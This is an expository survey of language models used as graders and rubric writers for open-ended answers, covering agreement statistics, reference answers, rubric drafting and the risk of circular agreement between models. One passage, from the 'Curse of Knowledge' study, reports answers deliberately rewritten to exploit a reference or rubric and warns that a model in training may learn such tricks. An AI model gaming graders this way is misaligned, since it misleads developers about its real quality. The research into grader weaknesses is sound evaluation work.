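# Language models as graders and rubric writers for open-ended answers, and the risk of circular agreement

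## How a language model grades an open-ended answer

A large language model can mark another model's work. It receives a question, an answer and some instructions, and returns a score or a verdict, usually with written reasons. The grader (often called the "judge" in the literature) is the model or person that marks the work, and the answerer is the model or person that produced it. Model graders now mark essays, medical advice and research reports. Their marks contribute to public rankings of models and, increasingly, to training, where they help determine what a model learns to write.

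Many questions, such as multiple-choice ones, don't need a language model to grade them, because a short program can compare each answer with a key. Open-ended questions have no such key. For example, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, asked six models to write an engaging travel blog post about a trip to Hawaii. Two excellent posts might not share a sentence. Older automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE score an answer by the word sequences it shares with a reference text, and Yu (2025), in *When AIs Judge AIs*, notes that these scores often track human judgment poorly on open-ended tasks. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, a paper on search systems, point out that many paraphrases can be equally valid, while a single changed word can spoil an answer. "Take the tablets with food" and "take the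 tablets without food" share almost all their words but give opposite instructions. A human reader sees the difference at once, but human reading is slow and expensive, so researchers turned to models.

### Three forms of grading

*LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes model grading as a function. The inputs are the answer or answers, the form of grading, the criteria and, optionally, a reference answer, which is a worked solution to compare against. The outputs are a result, an explanation and sometimes advice on improving the answer. Most of the practical differences come from the form of grading.

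In the simplest method, the grader reads one answer and gives it a score, say from 1 to 10. This takes one model call per answer, so it scales well, but nothing fixes what a 7 means. Zheng and colleagues warn that such scores may shift when the grader model changes and can miss small differences between two answers.

A grader can avoid the problem of the scale by comparing two answers and either picking the better one or declaring a tie. But the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of answerers. Ten answerers make 45 pairs per question, and a hundred make 4,950. The order of the answers can also change the verdict. When Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of very similar answers and then swapped them, it returned the same verdict only 65% of the time. Their remedy was to run every comparison in both orders and count conflicting verdicts as a tie.

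Li and colleagues report that scores and comparisons are not reliably interchangeable, even though anyone can turn a list of scores into a ranking. A grader may give one answer a 5 and another a 4, then choose the second when comparing them side by side. It may also choose A over B and B over C, but not A over C.

In the remaining form, the grader marks the answer criterion by criterion, using a rubric that lists the criteria and their weights. Each criterion is one checkable statement, and its weight is the number of points it adds or subtracts when the answer meets it. Suppose a patient asks, "I take lisinopril for blood pressure. Can I take ibuprofen for a sore back?" A rubric might give 5 points for warning that ibuprofen can strain the kidneys and weaken the effect of lisinopril, give 3 points for suggesting that the patient talk to a pharmacist, and subtract 5 for stating that the combination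 is always safe. An answer that only refers the patient to a pharmacist scores 3 out of 8, and the marks for each criterion show that it lost the other 5 points by leaving out the warning.

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics, orders these designs from coarse to fine. A holistic rubric gives a single overall judgment. An analytic rubric scores several dimensions separately, such as accuracy and clarity. An atomic rubric reduces every criterion to a yes-or-no question, like those in the ibuprofen example. A reference answer can accompany any of them.

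### From MT-Bench to rubrics

Model grading became standard practice after the 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions, each with a follow-up, on writing, mathematics, coding and other subjects. They also ran Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a question to two anonymous models and voted for the better reply. For MT-Bench, 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on answers from six models, and the researchers compared those votes with model graders' verdicts. GPT-4 agreed with the human voters more than 80% of the time, which LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023), the same group's announcement, described as comparable to the agreement between two people. GPT-4's single-answer marks became a column on the public leaderboard.

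The well-known figure of "over 80%" agreement between GPT-4 and people depends on how ties are treated. On the first question of each conversation, GPT-4 and the human voters agreed 85% of the time when both picked a winner, compared with 81% between two humans and 50% for random guessing. With ties counted, the figures drop to 66%, 63% and 33%. GPT-4 therefore agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another, but that was less often than "over 80%" suggests. Agreement also rose with the gap in quality between the models being compared, from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for badly mismatched ones. The votes recorded which answer people preferred, not which was correct, so a fluent wrong answer could win.

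Rubrics spread over the following years, partly because it is hard to tell from a single overall mark what went wrong. For HealthBench, a 2025 medical benchmark that Chen and colleagues describe, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria covering 5,000 conversations. Few projects can afford that much expert work, so many now have a model draft the criteria.

Developers now also use rubrics in training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, receives a reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce answers like those that received high rewards. A program can often compute the reward for mathematics or code, but usually not for advice or essays, so developers use the rubric score for those instead. A grader's mistakes matter more in training than in a benchmark because they can change how the model behaves, not just misstate its score.

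### Four roles, and what happens when one model fills them

A graded evaluation has up to four roles, each of which a person or a model can fill: the answerer, the writer of the reference answer, the rubric writer and the grader. Researchers have long given one model several of these roles. In the MT-Bench study, GPT-4 was both a grader and one of the six answerers. For mathematics questions, Zheng and colleagues had the grader solve the problem first, then gave it that solution as the reference answer. Chen and colleagues describe a more recent training system in which a single model proposes the task, solves it and verifies the solution.

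Suppose the model answering the patient with the sore back has wrongly learned that ibuprofen's only risk is to the stomach. Its answer is to take the tablets with food and not to worry. A developer then uses the same model to write a reference answer, which mentions only the stomach, and a rubric, which contains "advises taking ibuprofen with food" and "mentions stomach irritation". When the model grades the original answer against both, it gives full marks. The answer, reference, rubric and grade all agree, but a pharmacist would fail the answer because it leaves out ibuprofen's other risks.

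Circular agreement occurs when the answerer, rubric writer and grader agree because of what the models have in common, and someone takes that agreement as evidence of correctness. Using a different model for each role may not prevent this, because models trained on much the same text can have the same gaps. These gaps produce shared errors, which are mistakes that several models make on the same item more often than they would if their mistakes were independent.

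Ordinary grader error is often easier to detect than circular agreement. A grader may overlook a sentence, misread a criterion or be lenient on one run, but a second run or a second grader will often give a different grade, and a reader can check the grade against a sound reference answer. In the ibuprofen case there is no disagreement to notice. Circular agreement can also occur when the answer is right. If the model had had the information about the kidneys, its answer, reference and rubric would all have included it, and the full marks would have been deserved. The developer cannot tell from the agreement alone which of the two cases has occurred. Self-preference, a grader's tendency to mark its own or its family's answers more favourably than their quality warrants, is a separate problem, since a grader without this tendency would still pass the ibuprofen answer.

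Dietz and colleagues use "circularity" more narrowly, for cases where the grader's signal leaks into the system under test. They too treat it separately from models favouring their own text and from graders that all judge alike. *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024) reports a simulation with Umbrela, a tool that uses a language model to mark how relevant a document is to a query. The researchers used Umbrela to re-order the results of search systems that teams had entered in a public competition, and this improved the systems by human marks. But when they used Umbrela to grade the re-ordered results, it greatly overstated the systems' quality. Dietz and colleagues report that twelve systems scored above 0.95 on a scale that ends at 1, while human marks put the same twelve between 0.68 and 0.72. Umbrela and the human assessors also disagreed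 about which system was better in 18% of pairs, more than twice the rate before the re-ordering.

### What agreement statistics measure

Studies of model grading nearly always report how well graders agree with each other or with people. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items on which two graders give the same verdict. It can mislead because two graders who pass almost everything will often agree, even if neither reads the answers.

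Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the agreement that would arise if each grader handed out verdicts at random, at its own usual rate, and asks how much of the remaining room the graders have filled:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Suppose two graders each pass 90 of 100 answers and agree on 90 of them. Only one table fits those numbers:

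| | Grader B passes | Grader B fails |
|---|---|---|
| Grader A passes | 85 | 5 |
| Grader A fails | 5 | 5 |

By chance, both graders would pass an answer 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and both would fail it 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, so they would agree 82% of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. This lower figure is fair because, as the table shows, each grader failed ten answers but only five of those were the same.

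The same raw agreement can go with a much higher kappa. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a model grader and human annotators agreed on 89.3% of 664 rubric items, with a kappa of 0.76. These figures imply a chance rate of about 55%, so the verdicts must have been far less lopsided. When nearly all verdicts are the same, kappa can be near 0 even at 85% raw agreement, as Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025) note in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, a guide for medical researchers. *AdversaBench* (2026), a study of attacks on language models, gives the same warning for tests in which the answerer almost always fails. For this reason, *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement alongside the corrected figures, which seems sensible.

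To be comparable, two figures also need to describe the same items. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 model graders and reports that 85% agreement on MT-Bench corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48. The paper attributes the gap to chance, but ties probably account for about half of it, because the raw figure leaves them out and the kappa appears to include them. With three roughly equally common verdicts (first answer, second answer, tie), the chance rate is one third, and 85% agreement would give a kappa near 0.78. A kappa of 0.48 at that chance rate implies raw agreement of about 65%, close to the 66% that Zheng and colleagues found with ties counted.

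Krippendorff's alpha works on the same principle as kappa, comparing observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of graders and with ordered or numerical marks, where a 7 against an 8 should count as a smaller disagreement than a 2 against a 9. For the two graders in the table, alpha is about 0.45.

For numerical marks, many studies use the intraclass correlation instead. It estimates how much of the variation in marks comes from differences between the answers rather than from differences between graders or noise. The absolute-agreement version is lower when one grader always marks two points below another. An ordinary (Pearson) correlation is unaffected by that gap, because the two sets of marks still rise and fall together.

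How much graders appear to agree can depend on the statistic used. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, Song, Zheng and Xu (2026) had three leading models mark the answers of 32 models to 100 writing tasks. The graders agreed very closely on how the 32 models ranked by average mark (rank correlation 0.99), but much less on the marks for individual answers (Pearson correlation 0.72, intraclass correlation 0.67).

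None of these statistics measures correctness, because they are calculated only from the graders' marks. All 85 answers that both graders passed in the table could be wrong, and kappa would be the same. A grader's agreement with itself doesn't measure correctness either. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a coding benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 gave the same verdict in all five runs on 99.2% of rubric items, and the researchers rightly collected separate human marks to check its accuracy. Norman and colleagues found that one grader, Qwen 3 8B, had a repeat reliability of 0.992 on MT-Bench but favoured one position in a pair, choosing it about 69% of the time across both orders of the answers. On a benchmark whose labels record objective correctness, its kappa was only 0.29.

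Agreement between different graders can mislead in the same way. One answer that Song and colleagues studied was a pitch to investors for a for-profit school-tutoring company in China. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it 9.9 out of 10 and Claude 4.5 Opus gave it 9.3, with praise for its professional formatting and tone, although China had banned such businesses in 2021. The researchers then made each grader write out its own knowledge of the field before marking. Claude's mark fell to 6.5 and GPT-5.1 gave 3.7, while Gemini stayed at 9.9, so the graders agreed less after two of them had marked the pitch down.

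Kappa can still help show whether marks are correct when one of the two sets comes from an independent check, which is evidence about quality that does not come from the models under scrutiny, such as an official key or an expert's blind mark. The expert's mark needs to be blind because seeing a model's verdict can sway people. In the MT-Bench study, people who saw GPT-4's verdict after disagreeing with it were willing to change their own choice in 34% of cases.

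## Getting a reference answer, and who writes it

A reference answer is optional, but it makes grading easier because the grader can compare two texts instead of working out what a good answer contains. The comparison is only as good as the reference, so anyone building an evaluation has to decide early whether to get it from an official key, an expert, a single model or several models combined.

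### What each source costs and risks

Official answers come from examining boards, public agencies and similar bodies that have already had to settle the question for their own purposes. They are easy to collect and make human checking easier. For *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a benchmark of questions about legislation, two of the researchers marked a model's answers with access to the official answers and the relevant legal texts. They agreed closely (kappa 0.88) and reported that the task did not require specialist legal knowledge. The main drawback is limited supply, since examining boards often release no key for essays. A key that is public may also have entered the models' training data.

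Experts can write reference answers where no answer key exists, as instructors did for BusinessCaseBench, but the work is slow. Specialists in business and finance helped write 160 questions with worked answers for *No Free Labels* (2025), a study of how references affect grading. Each question took about an hour, and every answer was checked at least twice.

A model can write a reference in seconds, but it may be wrong. The same researchers checked the references GPT-4 had written for 40 mathematics and reasoning questions in MT-Bench and found 15 incorrect or inconsistent. A grader that writes its own references gets the least help on the questions it answers wrongly, where it needs help most. When GPT-4o compared pairs of answers against its own answer, its verdicts on questions it had got wrong agreed with those of human markers only slightly more than expected by chance (kappa 0.14).

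*No Free Labels* recommends having people check reference answers drafted by a model, which takes less work than writing them all. References that GPT-4o wrote and people confirmed as correct worked nearly as well as human-written ones. The comparison slightly favors the human-written references, because the human markers saw those references and were told to treat them as correct.

Several models can also produce a reference together, for example if each answers the question and the majority answer is kept. This takes a few more model calls and removes errors that only one model makes, but it keeps errors that most of them share. In the ibuprofen case, three models with the same gap would agree on a wrong reference, and their agreement would make it look more trustworthy than one model's draft.

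### How much an official answer helps

In *SciEx* (2024), a benchmark of scientific exams, adding reference answers generally brought model graders closer to expert markers. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, examined which part of the marking material improves grading. The study tests ANY-TO-BENCH, a tool that turns published exams into benchmarks. A strong model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reads the exam documents once and extracts each question, along with its official answer and marking criteria if the examining board has published them. Cheaper models then do all the grading.

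Lin chose 24 open-ended questions, each worth 1 to 25 points, from Taiwanese national exams in eight subjects. Lin ran two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three settings for how much it reasons before replying. These six versions both answered the questions and graded the answers. Lin added a blank answer sheet and a sheet of official answers, then had each grader mark all eight sheets three times, for 3,456 verdicts in total.

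The graders were almost interchangeable. Differences between answers accounted for 95.6% of the variation in scores, and differences between graders for 0.2%. More reasoning raised GPT-5.6 Luna's exam result from 0.790 to 0.934 of full marks, but changed the average mark it gave to others by only 0.001. More expensive graders, including GPT-5.6 Sol, gave much the same marks. Neither model favoured its own answers, but two models are too few to rule out that bias in general.

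The two artificial sheets also scored as expected. The blank sheet always got zero, and the official answers averaged 0.990 of full marks. The second is a weak test, because a grader that has the official answer only has to recognise a copy of it. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German law cases, adds two harder controls: the reference solution to a different case, and an answer that only repeats the facts. These can expose a grader that rewards legal-sounding prose, because it would give either of them a high mark.

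Lin then removed parts of the marking material for twelve of the questions and had the six graders mark every sheet again. Removing the criteria but keeping the official answer had no measurable effect. The intraclass correlation was 0.880 with all the material and 0.888 with the official answer alone. Removing the official answer as well lowered the correlation to 0.628 and raised scores by 7.4% of full marks.

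Grading a question without a reference is much like answering it, so the damage depended on whether the graders could solve the question themselves. On a mathematics question and a civics question that they could work out, the gap between their marks for strong and weak answers stayed as wide as before. On questions that they could only check against the key, the gap shrank to about a third. More reasoning also began to help, bringing the graders' marks closer to those they had given with the full material.

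The experiment suggests that the criteria add little once the grader has the official answer. This is a narrower claim than Lin's conclusion that the official answer accounts for nearly all the benefit. The experiment did not test the criteria without the answer, and they might have been enough by themselves, since both came from the same exam documents.

The study is also small. The ablations (tests that removed material) used only one round of marking, and three of the twelve questions had no official answer to remove. No person marked any of the answers, so the results show only that the graders were consistent. The essays, the most open-ended items, are the least informative because the six on each question scored within 0.04 of one another whatever material the graders were given. Lin cannot say whether the essays were equally good or the graders could not tell them apart.

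These official answers came from outside the models, so the ablations show how much a sound outside answer helps a grader, but not whether a model-written one would help as much. That is their most important limit for deciding who writes the reference. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) set models a graduate economics exam. Two graders, each given a verified answer and a worked solution, agreed on 97.6% of responses, but graders given the same wrong solution might well agree just as often.

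### When a correct reference misleads

A reference usually gives only one of the many good answers to an open-ended question. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) tested graders on finding errors in news summaries. When graders saw the original article, a larger share of their complaints pointed to real errors. Adding a correct reference summary beside the article removed 82% of that gain. With the reference summary but no article, graders did no better than with neither, scoring 0.552 against 0.565 on a measure where 0.5 is chance. A likely explanation is that graders mistook true details for errors when the reference left them out. References did help on questions with a single right answer.

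Incomplete reference answers lead to grading errors even when the answers are short and factual. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) examined 624 answers that a model had marked right or wrong against lists of accepted answers. The grader wrongly passed 5 and wrongly failed 66, mostly where the lists were incomplete. The model grader in *Beyond Case Law* was also stricter than people. It failed answers that people passed in 10.8% of cases, and passed answers that people failed in 0.9%.

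Feng and colleagues therefore built a grader that accepts any answer matching the list and looks up facts to check the rest. It searches using only the question, so a wrong answer cannot bias the search towards evidence that supports it. Its average error on new answers was 0.077, compared with 0.112 for the best ordinary grader. This method works when facts can show whether an answer is correct, but it is less clear what a grader should look up to decide whether an unusual essay is as good as the reference essay.

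Graders can also give an answer too much credit because it resembles the reference. *Curse of Knowledge* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested DeepSeek-V3 on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. A model-written reference raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy at picking the better answer from 69.2% to 74.0%. The researchers then had another model rewrite the weaker answer to exploit the reference without changing the answer's meaning. On these altered pairs, DeepSeek-V3 was slightly less accurate with the reference (58.1%) than without it (59.7%).

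The problem remained when the references were official solutions from mathematics Olympiads. The grader QwQ-32B had correctly located the errors in a set of flawed answers. After the researchers altered those answers to follow the reference solution more closely, it failed to locate the error in 47% of cases, compared with 11% for unaltered answers. Flawed rubrics could also be exploited. In creative writing, altering a piece to take advantage of what the criteria left out noticeably raised Qwen2.5-32B's score in 27% of cases, compared with 15% for unaltered pieces. These were deliberate attacks, and ordinary answerers do not see the reference, but a model in training may gradually learn the same tricks without anyone intending it.

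### When the reference is wrong

*No Free Labels* edited correct reference answers so that each contained a mistake that changed the final answer. Graders given these references marked many correct answers wrong. They did better with a reference answer to an unrelated question, or with none at all, presumably because irrelevant text is easy to ignore.

The graders sometimes disregarded a wrong reference. One edited reference swapped the definitions of an annuity and an individual retirement account (an American savings plan). GPT-4o identified the mistake and passed the correct answer, although it had been told that the reference was always right.

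Lee, Hwang and colleagues studied this kind of conflict in 13 graders in *Judging Against the Reference* (2026). They took questions with short factual answers, replaced each reference with a wrong one and prepared two answers, one matching the original and one matching the replacement. A grader that follows its instructions should pass whichever answer matches the reference it is given. On a set of science questions, GPT-4o did this 98.5% of the time with the original references. When the replacement was a random answer of the same type, it did so 49.8% of the time, about what guessing would achieve. In most of the failures, it rejected an answer that plainly matched the replacement.

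The drop seems to occur because the replacement answer conflicts with what the grader has already learned. It almost disappeared when the replacement matched the grader's own mistaken answer. Graders resisted replacements most on stable, well-known facts and least on facts that change quickly, which is fortunate because their knowledge of quickly changing facts is more likely to be out of date. Firmer instructions narrowed GPT-4o's drop on the science questions from 48.7 points to 34.1, but asking it to reason step by step widened the drop to 66.2.

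Whether this resistance is a fault depends on whether the grader or the reference is right. It makes the score less accurate when the grader rejects a newly revised medical guideline, but it protects the score when the reference is absurd. Lee and colleagues treat it as a fault because a grader is supposed to apply the standard it receives.

When the reference was replaced with a wrong but plausible answer, GPT-4o still followed it 77.1% of the time on the science questions and more often on the other three sets of questions. This matters for model-written references because a model's mistakes usually look plausible, so a grader is likely to miss many of them. GPT-5 followed the plausible replacements 98.1% of the time and the random ones 95.3%. As graders get better at following instructions, they will also follow wrong references more faithfully.

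### Can models vouch for a model-written reference?

Some benchmarks are too large for experts to write. *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark* (Naser, Bani Awwad and colleagues, 2026) describes 57,750 questions across nine fields of engineering. At an hour per question, one person would need nearly 30 years of full-time work to write them. GPT-5 Mini wrote the questions and the reference answers instead. Seven models answered a sample of more than 5,000 questions, and three graders compared each answer with the reference and scored it from 1 to 5. GPT-5 came first with an average of 4.48, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4 with 4.31. No engineer had verified the references, and the paper gives four arguments that the results are not circular.

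It first argues that the benchmark only compares models, so an error in a reference affects them all equally and leaves the ranking intact. This holds when no answerer shares the error, as with an invented constant, because every answerer loses marks, but it fails when some answerers do share it. Suppose a reference uses the wrong formula for the load on a beam. An answerer that makes the same mistake gets 5, and one that uses the right formula gets 2.

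A few shared errors could change a close ranking. GPT-5 led Claude Sonnet 4 by 0.17 points. If GPT-5 shared the reference's error while Claude was right on 6% of all questions, and Claude lost 3 points on each, that would account for the whole lead. The paper doesn't show that this happened, but the same company made GPT-5 and the model that wrote the references, so some shared errors are plausible. They could hardly explain the much larger gap between GPT-5 and the weakest model, Llama 3.1 8B, which averaged 2.96. The argument also doesn't support the paper's conclusion that leading models show "near-expert performance", which is a claim about absolute quality.

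The next argument, that the reference writer, the answerers and the graders "share no training pipeline", is hard to accept as stated. OpenAI made the reference writer (GPT-5 Mini), the top answerer (GPT-5) and one of the graders (GPT-4.1 Mini), while Anthropic and Mistral each supplied both an answerer and a grader. Using graders from three companies still has some value. Naser and colleagues report that the ranking stayed the same whichever grader they consulted, so favouritism by one of them cannot explain GPT-5's lead. But all three graders used the same references, so their agreement is not evidence that those references were right.

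The third argument relies on agreement among the answerers. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3.1 all scored at least 4 on 68.8% of the questions. The paper argues that if the reference had been wrong, at least one of them would have given a different answer and lost marks. This assumes that strong models do not share the reference's errors, which is the point in dispute. The assumption is reasonable for a slip in a long calculation, because four models are unlikely to arrive at the same wrong number. It is much weaker for a common misconception or an outdated building standard. The paper warns that questions about codes and design may rely on superseded material, and models trained on older documents could all repeat it.

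Experiments by Lee and colleagues suggest that the argument could also fail because a grader may disregard a reference that contradicts what it has learned and give a correct answer a high mark. All three strong answerers could then score well against a wrong reference, and nobody could tell from the scores that it was wrong.

Finally, the paper looks for wrong references by counting the questions on which the strong models scored 3 or below, since a wrong reference should make graders penalise correct answers. Only 1.7% of questions qualified, and the paper treats this as an upper limit on how many references contain made-up content. But the count misses errors that the strong models share and errors that the graders overlook or penalise only lightly, so the true share could be higher. The count may also include sound references to questions that were hard. The flagged questions are still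 a good place for an engineer to start checking. Naser and colleagues plan to have experts validate a sample of the references, which would provide a test that none of the four arguments can.

### Official answers behind model-written criteria

*BLUEX v2* (Santos, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) seems more circular in design at first. Its benchmark has 395 written-answer questions, divided into 919 parts, from the entrance exams of two Brazilian universities. Sabiá-4 wrote the criteria, graded the answers and was also one of the 21 answerers. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes Sabiá-4. The model scored 8.60 out of 10, against 9.10 for the top scorer, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

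Unlike in the engineering benchmark, the standard came from outside. The universities had published the answers they expected, and Sabiá-4 only broke each one down into yes-or-no criteria. If Sabiá-4 had learned something false about photosynthesis, the official answer would contradict it.

The researchers also had two people check a sample of 200 verdicts, each on a single criterion. They agreed with each other 94.5% of the time (kappa 0.82). Sabiá-4 agreed with one of them 89.5% of the time (kappa 0.69) and with the other 87.0% (kappa 0.64), and most of its mistakes were too lenient. The researchers saw no sign that it favoured any family of models, but the sample covered answers from only five models to 11 question parts, so they could easily have missed a modest bias.

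A larger gap in the human check is that the reviewers applied criteria Sabiá-4 had written, so they tested its grading but not its criteria. If the criteria left out an essential point, neither Sabiá-4 nor the reviewers would have marked an answer down for missing it. Sabiá-4 also couldn't detect the omission while grading, because it no longer had the official answer. Lin's ablations suggest that keeping the official answer available during grading would be an easy safeguard.

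Converting an official answer into criteria can affect the marks considerably even when nothing is left out, as an example from Santos and colleagues shows. The question asks what ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells, does in muscle contraction. The official answer is that it supplies the energy to detach the cross-bridges between two proteins, actin and myosin. Sabiá-4 turned this into three criteria: ATP supplies energy, the answer mentions the detachment, and it names the two proteins. Each counts equally, so an answer that leaves out only the detachment, the main point of the question, still earns two-thirds of the marks.

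## Drafting criteria and setting weights

Sabiá-4 broke an official answer into criteria, but most open-ended questions have no official answer, so the rubric writer needs another source. In their survey of rubrics, Chen and colleagues sort drafting methods by the source of the criteria, which may be the task itself, sample answers, or outside material such as academic surveys and court judgments. The source determines whether a rubric can include anything the model didn't already know, and so whether it can reveal gaps in the model's knowledge.

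### What the rubric writer sees

The easiest method is to show a model the question and ask for criteria with point values. In *RubricRAG*, Dhole and Agichtein (2026) told Qwen3-14B to act as a physician writing criteria for a health assistant's next reply. The model received only the question and the instructions, so everything else in the criteria came from the model itself.

In one question, a woman in labour at a rural health post with no surgery unit asked what to do if there were complications. Physicians wrote 14 criteria for grading answers. One gave 7 points for telling her to raise her hips if the umbilical cord slipped out, and another deducted 10 for suggesting manoeuvres that nobody in labour can perform on herself. Qwen3-14B wrote ten criteria, mostly general, such as recommending a transfer and acknowledging uncertainty.

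The draft also used negative points incorrectly. All five criteria that carried them described good behaviour, such as "Avoids making definitive diagnoses without clinical assessment" at −2, so a careful answer would lose points on each. The positive points totalled 17 and the negative points −17, so an answer meeting all ten criteria would score zero. Mistakes like this may help explain why physicians' answers averaged −0.035 under question-only rubrics, compared with 0.366 under physicians' rubrics.

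A rubric drafted from the question alone can be worse than none. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026), Shen, Qiu and colleagues had GPT-4o pick the better answer in 350 difficult pairs from the JudgeBench benchmark. It was right 55.6% of the time without a rubric and 42.9% with a question-only rubric. The second figure is below chance, probably because both answers meet vague criteria and tie. Dhole and Agichtein saw many such ties with broad criteria, even those from HealthBench itself.

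The rubric writer can also work from a reference answer. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had models turn each reference into 7 to 20 criteria, labelled Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall. A prompt in *RubricHub* (2026) asks for 3 to 25 criteria that penalize ways an answer could fall short of the reference. With this method, the outside information comes from the reference, which may contain a physician's knowledge or only that of a stronger model.

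Gunjal and colleagues measured the value of a reference indirectly, by training models against different rubrics and testing them on HealthBench. The trained model scored 32.0% with rubrics drafted without a reference, 35.9% with rubrics drafted from one, and 34.8% with human-written rubrics. Still, a rubric based on one reference is narrow. Physicians' answers averaged 0.366 under physicians' own criteria. A small model did that grading, but the score suggests that a single good answer leaves out much of what other experts would ask for.

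*ARES* (2026) describes a system in which a model reads a source document and writes the question, the reference answer and the weighted criteria together. The document provides outside information, but if the model misreads it, the same mistake can enter all three.

Another approach is to show the rubric writer several answers and ask what separates the good from the bad. With one prompt in *MatrixReward* (2026), the rubric writer sees four answers in order of their existing scores and proposes three to five criteria, each with a weight from 1 to 3. The scores bring human preferences into the rubric only if people gave them. When a model gave them, the only outside input is other models' answers.

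Shen and colleagues showed the rubric writer eight sample answers, four from GPT-4o and four from Gemini 2.5 Pro. With the resulting rubrics, GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench rose to 66.8%. This was the best result in four comparisons across two graders and two benchmarks. In the other three, the grader was still slightly less accurate with the rubric than without one.

It matters a lot which model's answers the rubric writer works from. In a fuller version of the method, GPT-4o reached 62.3% when it drafted from its own answers alone and 72.4% when it drafted from Gemini's. Another model's answers can therefore supply some of what the rubric writer would miss, but not what both models miss.

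Dhole and Agichtein's method, RubricRAG, searches for similar questions that already have rubrics written by experts, and puts those rubrics in the prompt as examples. The HealthBench tests used 20 such questions. For the woman in labour, the new draft covered what to monitor while waiting for transport and how to prepare for the journey, and only one of its five negative criteria had the wrong sign.

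By a loose test of similarity, the draft missed 41% of the experts' criteria, down from 56%, and 42% of the drafted criteria had no expert counterpart, also down from 56%. But the drafted criteria repeated each other more. For example, one rewarded advice to transfer and another penalised its absence. The rank correlation between scores under the drafted rubrics and scores under the physicians' rubrics rose from 0.43 to 0.55.

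*Retrieval-Augmented Agentic Rubric Generation for Reliable Medical Response Evaluation* (Chen, Maiga and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that retrieves medical evidence instead of rubrics. Llama 3.3 70B writes search queries, collects passages from approved medical sites and splits them into single facts. It then drafts criteria and checks them against the facts for gaps. On 254 HealthBench conversations, the rubrics covered about 50% of the points in the physicians' criteria, compared with about 41% for rubrics that GPT-4o drafted from the question alone. This method seems the most likely of all these to fix the ibuprofen rubric, because a reliable page on the drug would mention the kidneys. The model still writes the queries, though, so they could leave out a risk it hasn't identified.

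### Splitting, adding and removing criteria

A first draft usually contains some criteria that nearly every answer meets. "Mentions the risks of ibuprofen" would pass an answer that warns only about the stomach. Shen and colleagues' method, Recursive Rubric Decomposition, looks for such criteria and splits them:

1. A model drafts criteria from the question and eight sample answers.
2. If more than two of the eight answers meet a criterion, the model breaks it into narrower ones.
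3. A filter removes any criterion that favours answers from a weaker model (Llama 3 8B) over answers from a stronger one (GPT-4o).
4. A model removes criteria that largely repeat others.
5. The cycle repeats until the filters have rejected 15 proposals.

Refinement increased the average JudgeBench rubric from 7.4 criteria to about 20. GPT-4o's accuracy was 66.8% with the unrefined rubrics and 70.0% with the refined ones when their criteria were weighted equally.

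Shen and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for removing repetition. Suppose that a rubric has *m* equally weighted criteria. Each points towards the better answer by the same average amount μ, with noise of variance σ², and the noise in any two criteria has correlation ρ. The chance that the rubric picks the wrong answer is then at most

exp( −(μ² / 2σ²) × m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) )

The fraction on the right is the effective number of independent criteria. When ρ is 0, it equals *m*. When ρ is 0.2, twenty criteria count as about four, and no number of criteria can count as more than five. The bound also assumes that every criterion favors better answers on average. A criterion based on a misconception favors worse answers, and adding more like it makes the rubric worse.

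In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) put more work into finding what a draft has left out. Their pipeline has GPT-5.1 write five drafts, then scores each criterion by its "strong–weak edge", the share of a strong model's answers that meet it minus the share of a weak model's. If four of five strong answers and one of three weak answers meet a criterion, its edge is 0.80 − 0.33 = 0.47. The draft with the highest average edge becomes the base.

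The pipeline then adds criteria in four steps. First, it takes useful ones from the rejected drafts. Second, it checks that the rubric covers every requirement in the question. Third, a model writes deliberately bad answers that the rubric might miss, and a reviewer that cannot see the rubric lists their defects. Defects that the rubric doesn't yet cover become criteria. Fourth, the pipeline repeats this process with an answer written to satisfy the whole rubric, but looks for omissions. Finally, it removes criteria with an edge below −0.10 and those that an evasive answer could meet.

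To test the generated rubric, the researchers used it and an expert-written one to rank answers from eight models across four benchmarks. The average rank correlation was 0.359 for a single draft, 0.408 after one round of additions and removals, and 0.428 after two. Recursive Rubric Decomposition reached 0.393. Probing with bad answers produced the largest gain of any one step, from 0.362 to 0.388. A correlation of 0.428 still leaves a lot of disagreement with the experts, and Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review the finished rubric.

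Rubricon can use expert material where it exists. It received experts' reasoning on one of the four benchmarks, physicians' example answers on another, and no expert material on the other two. The revision steps rely mostly on models' judgments, though a person chooses which model counts as strong.

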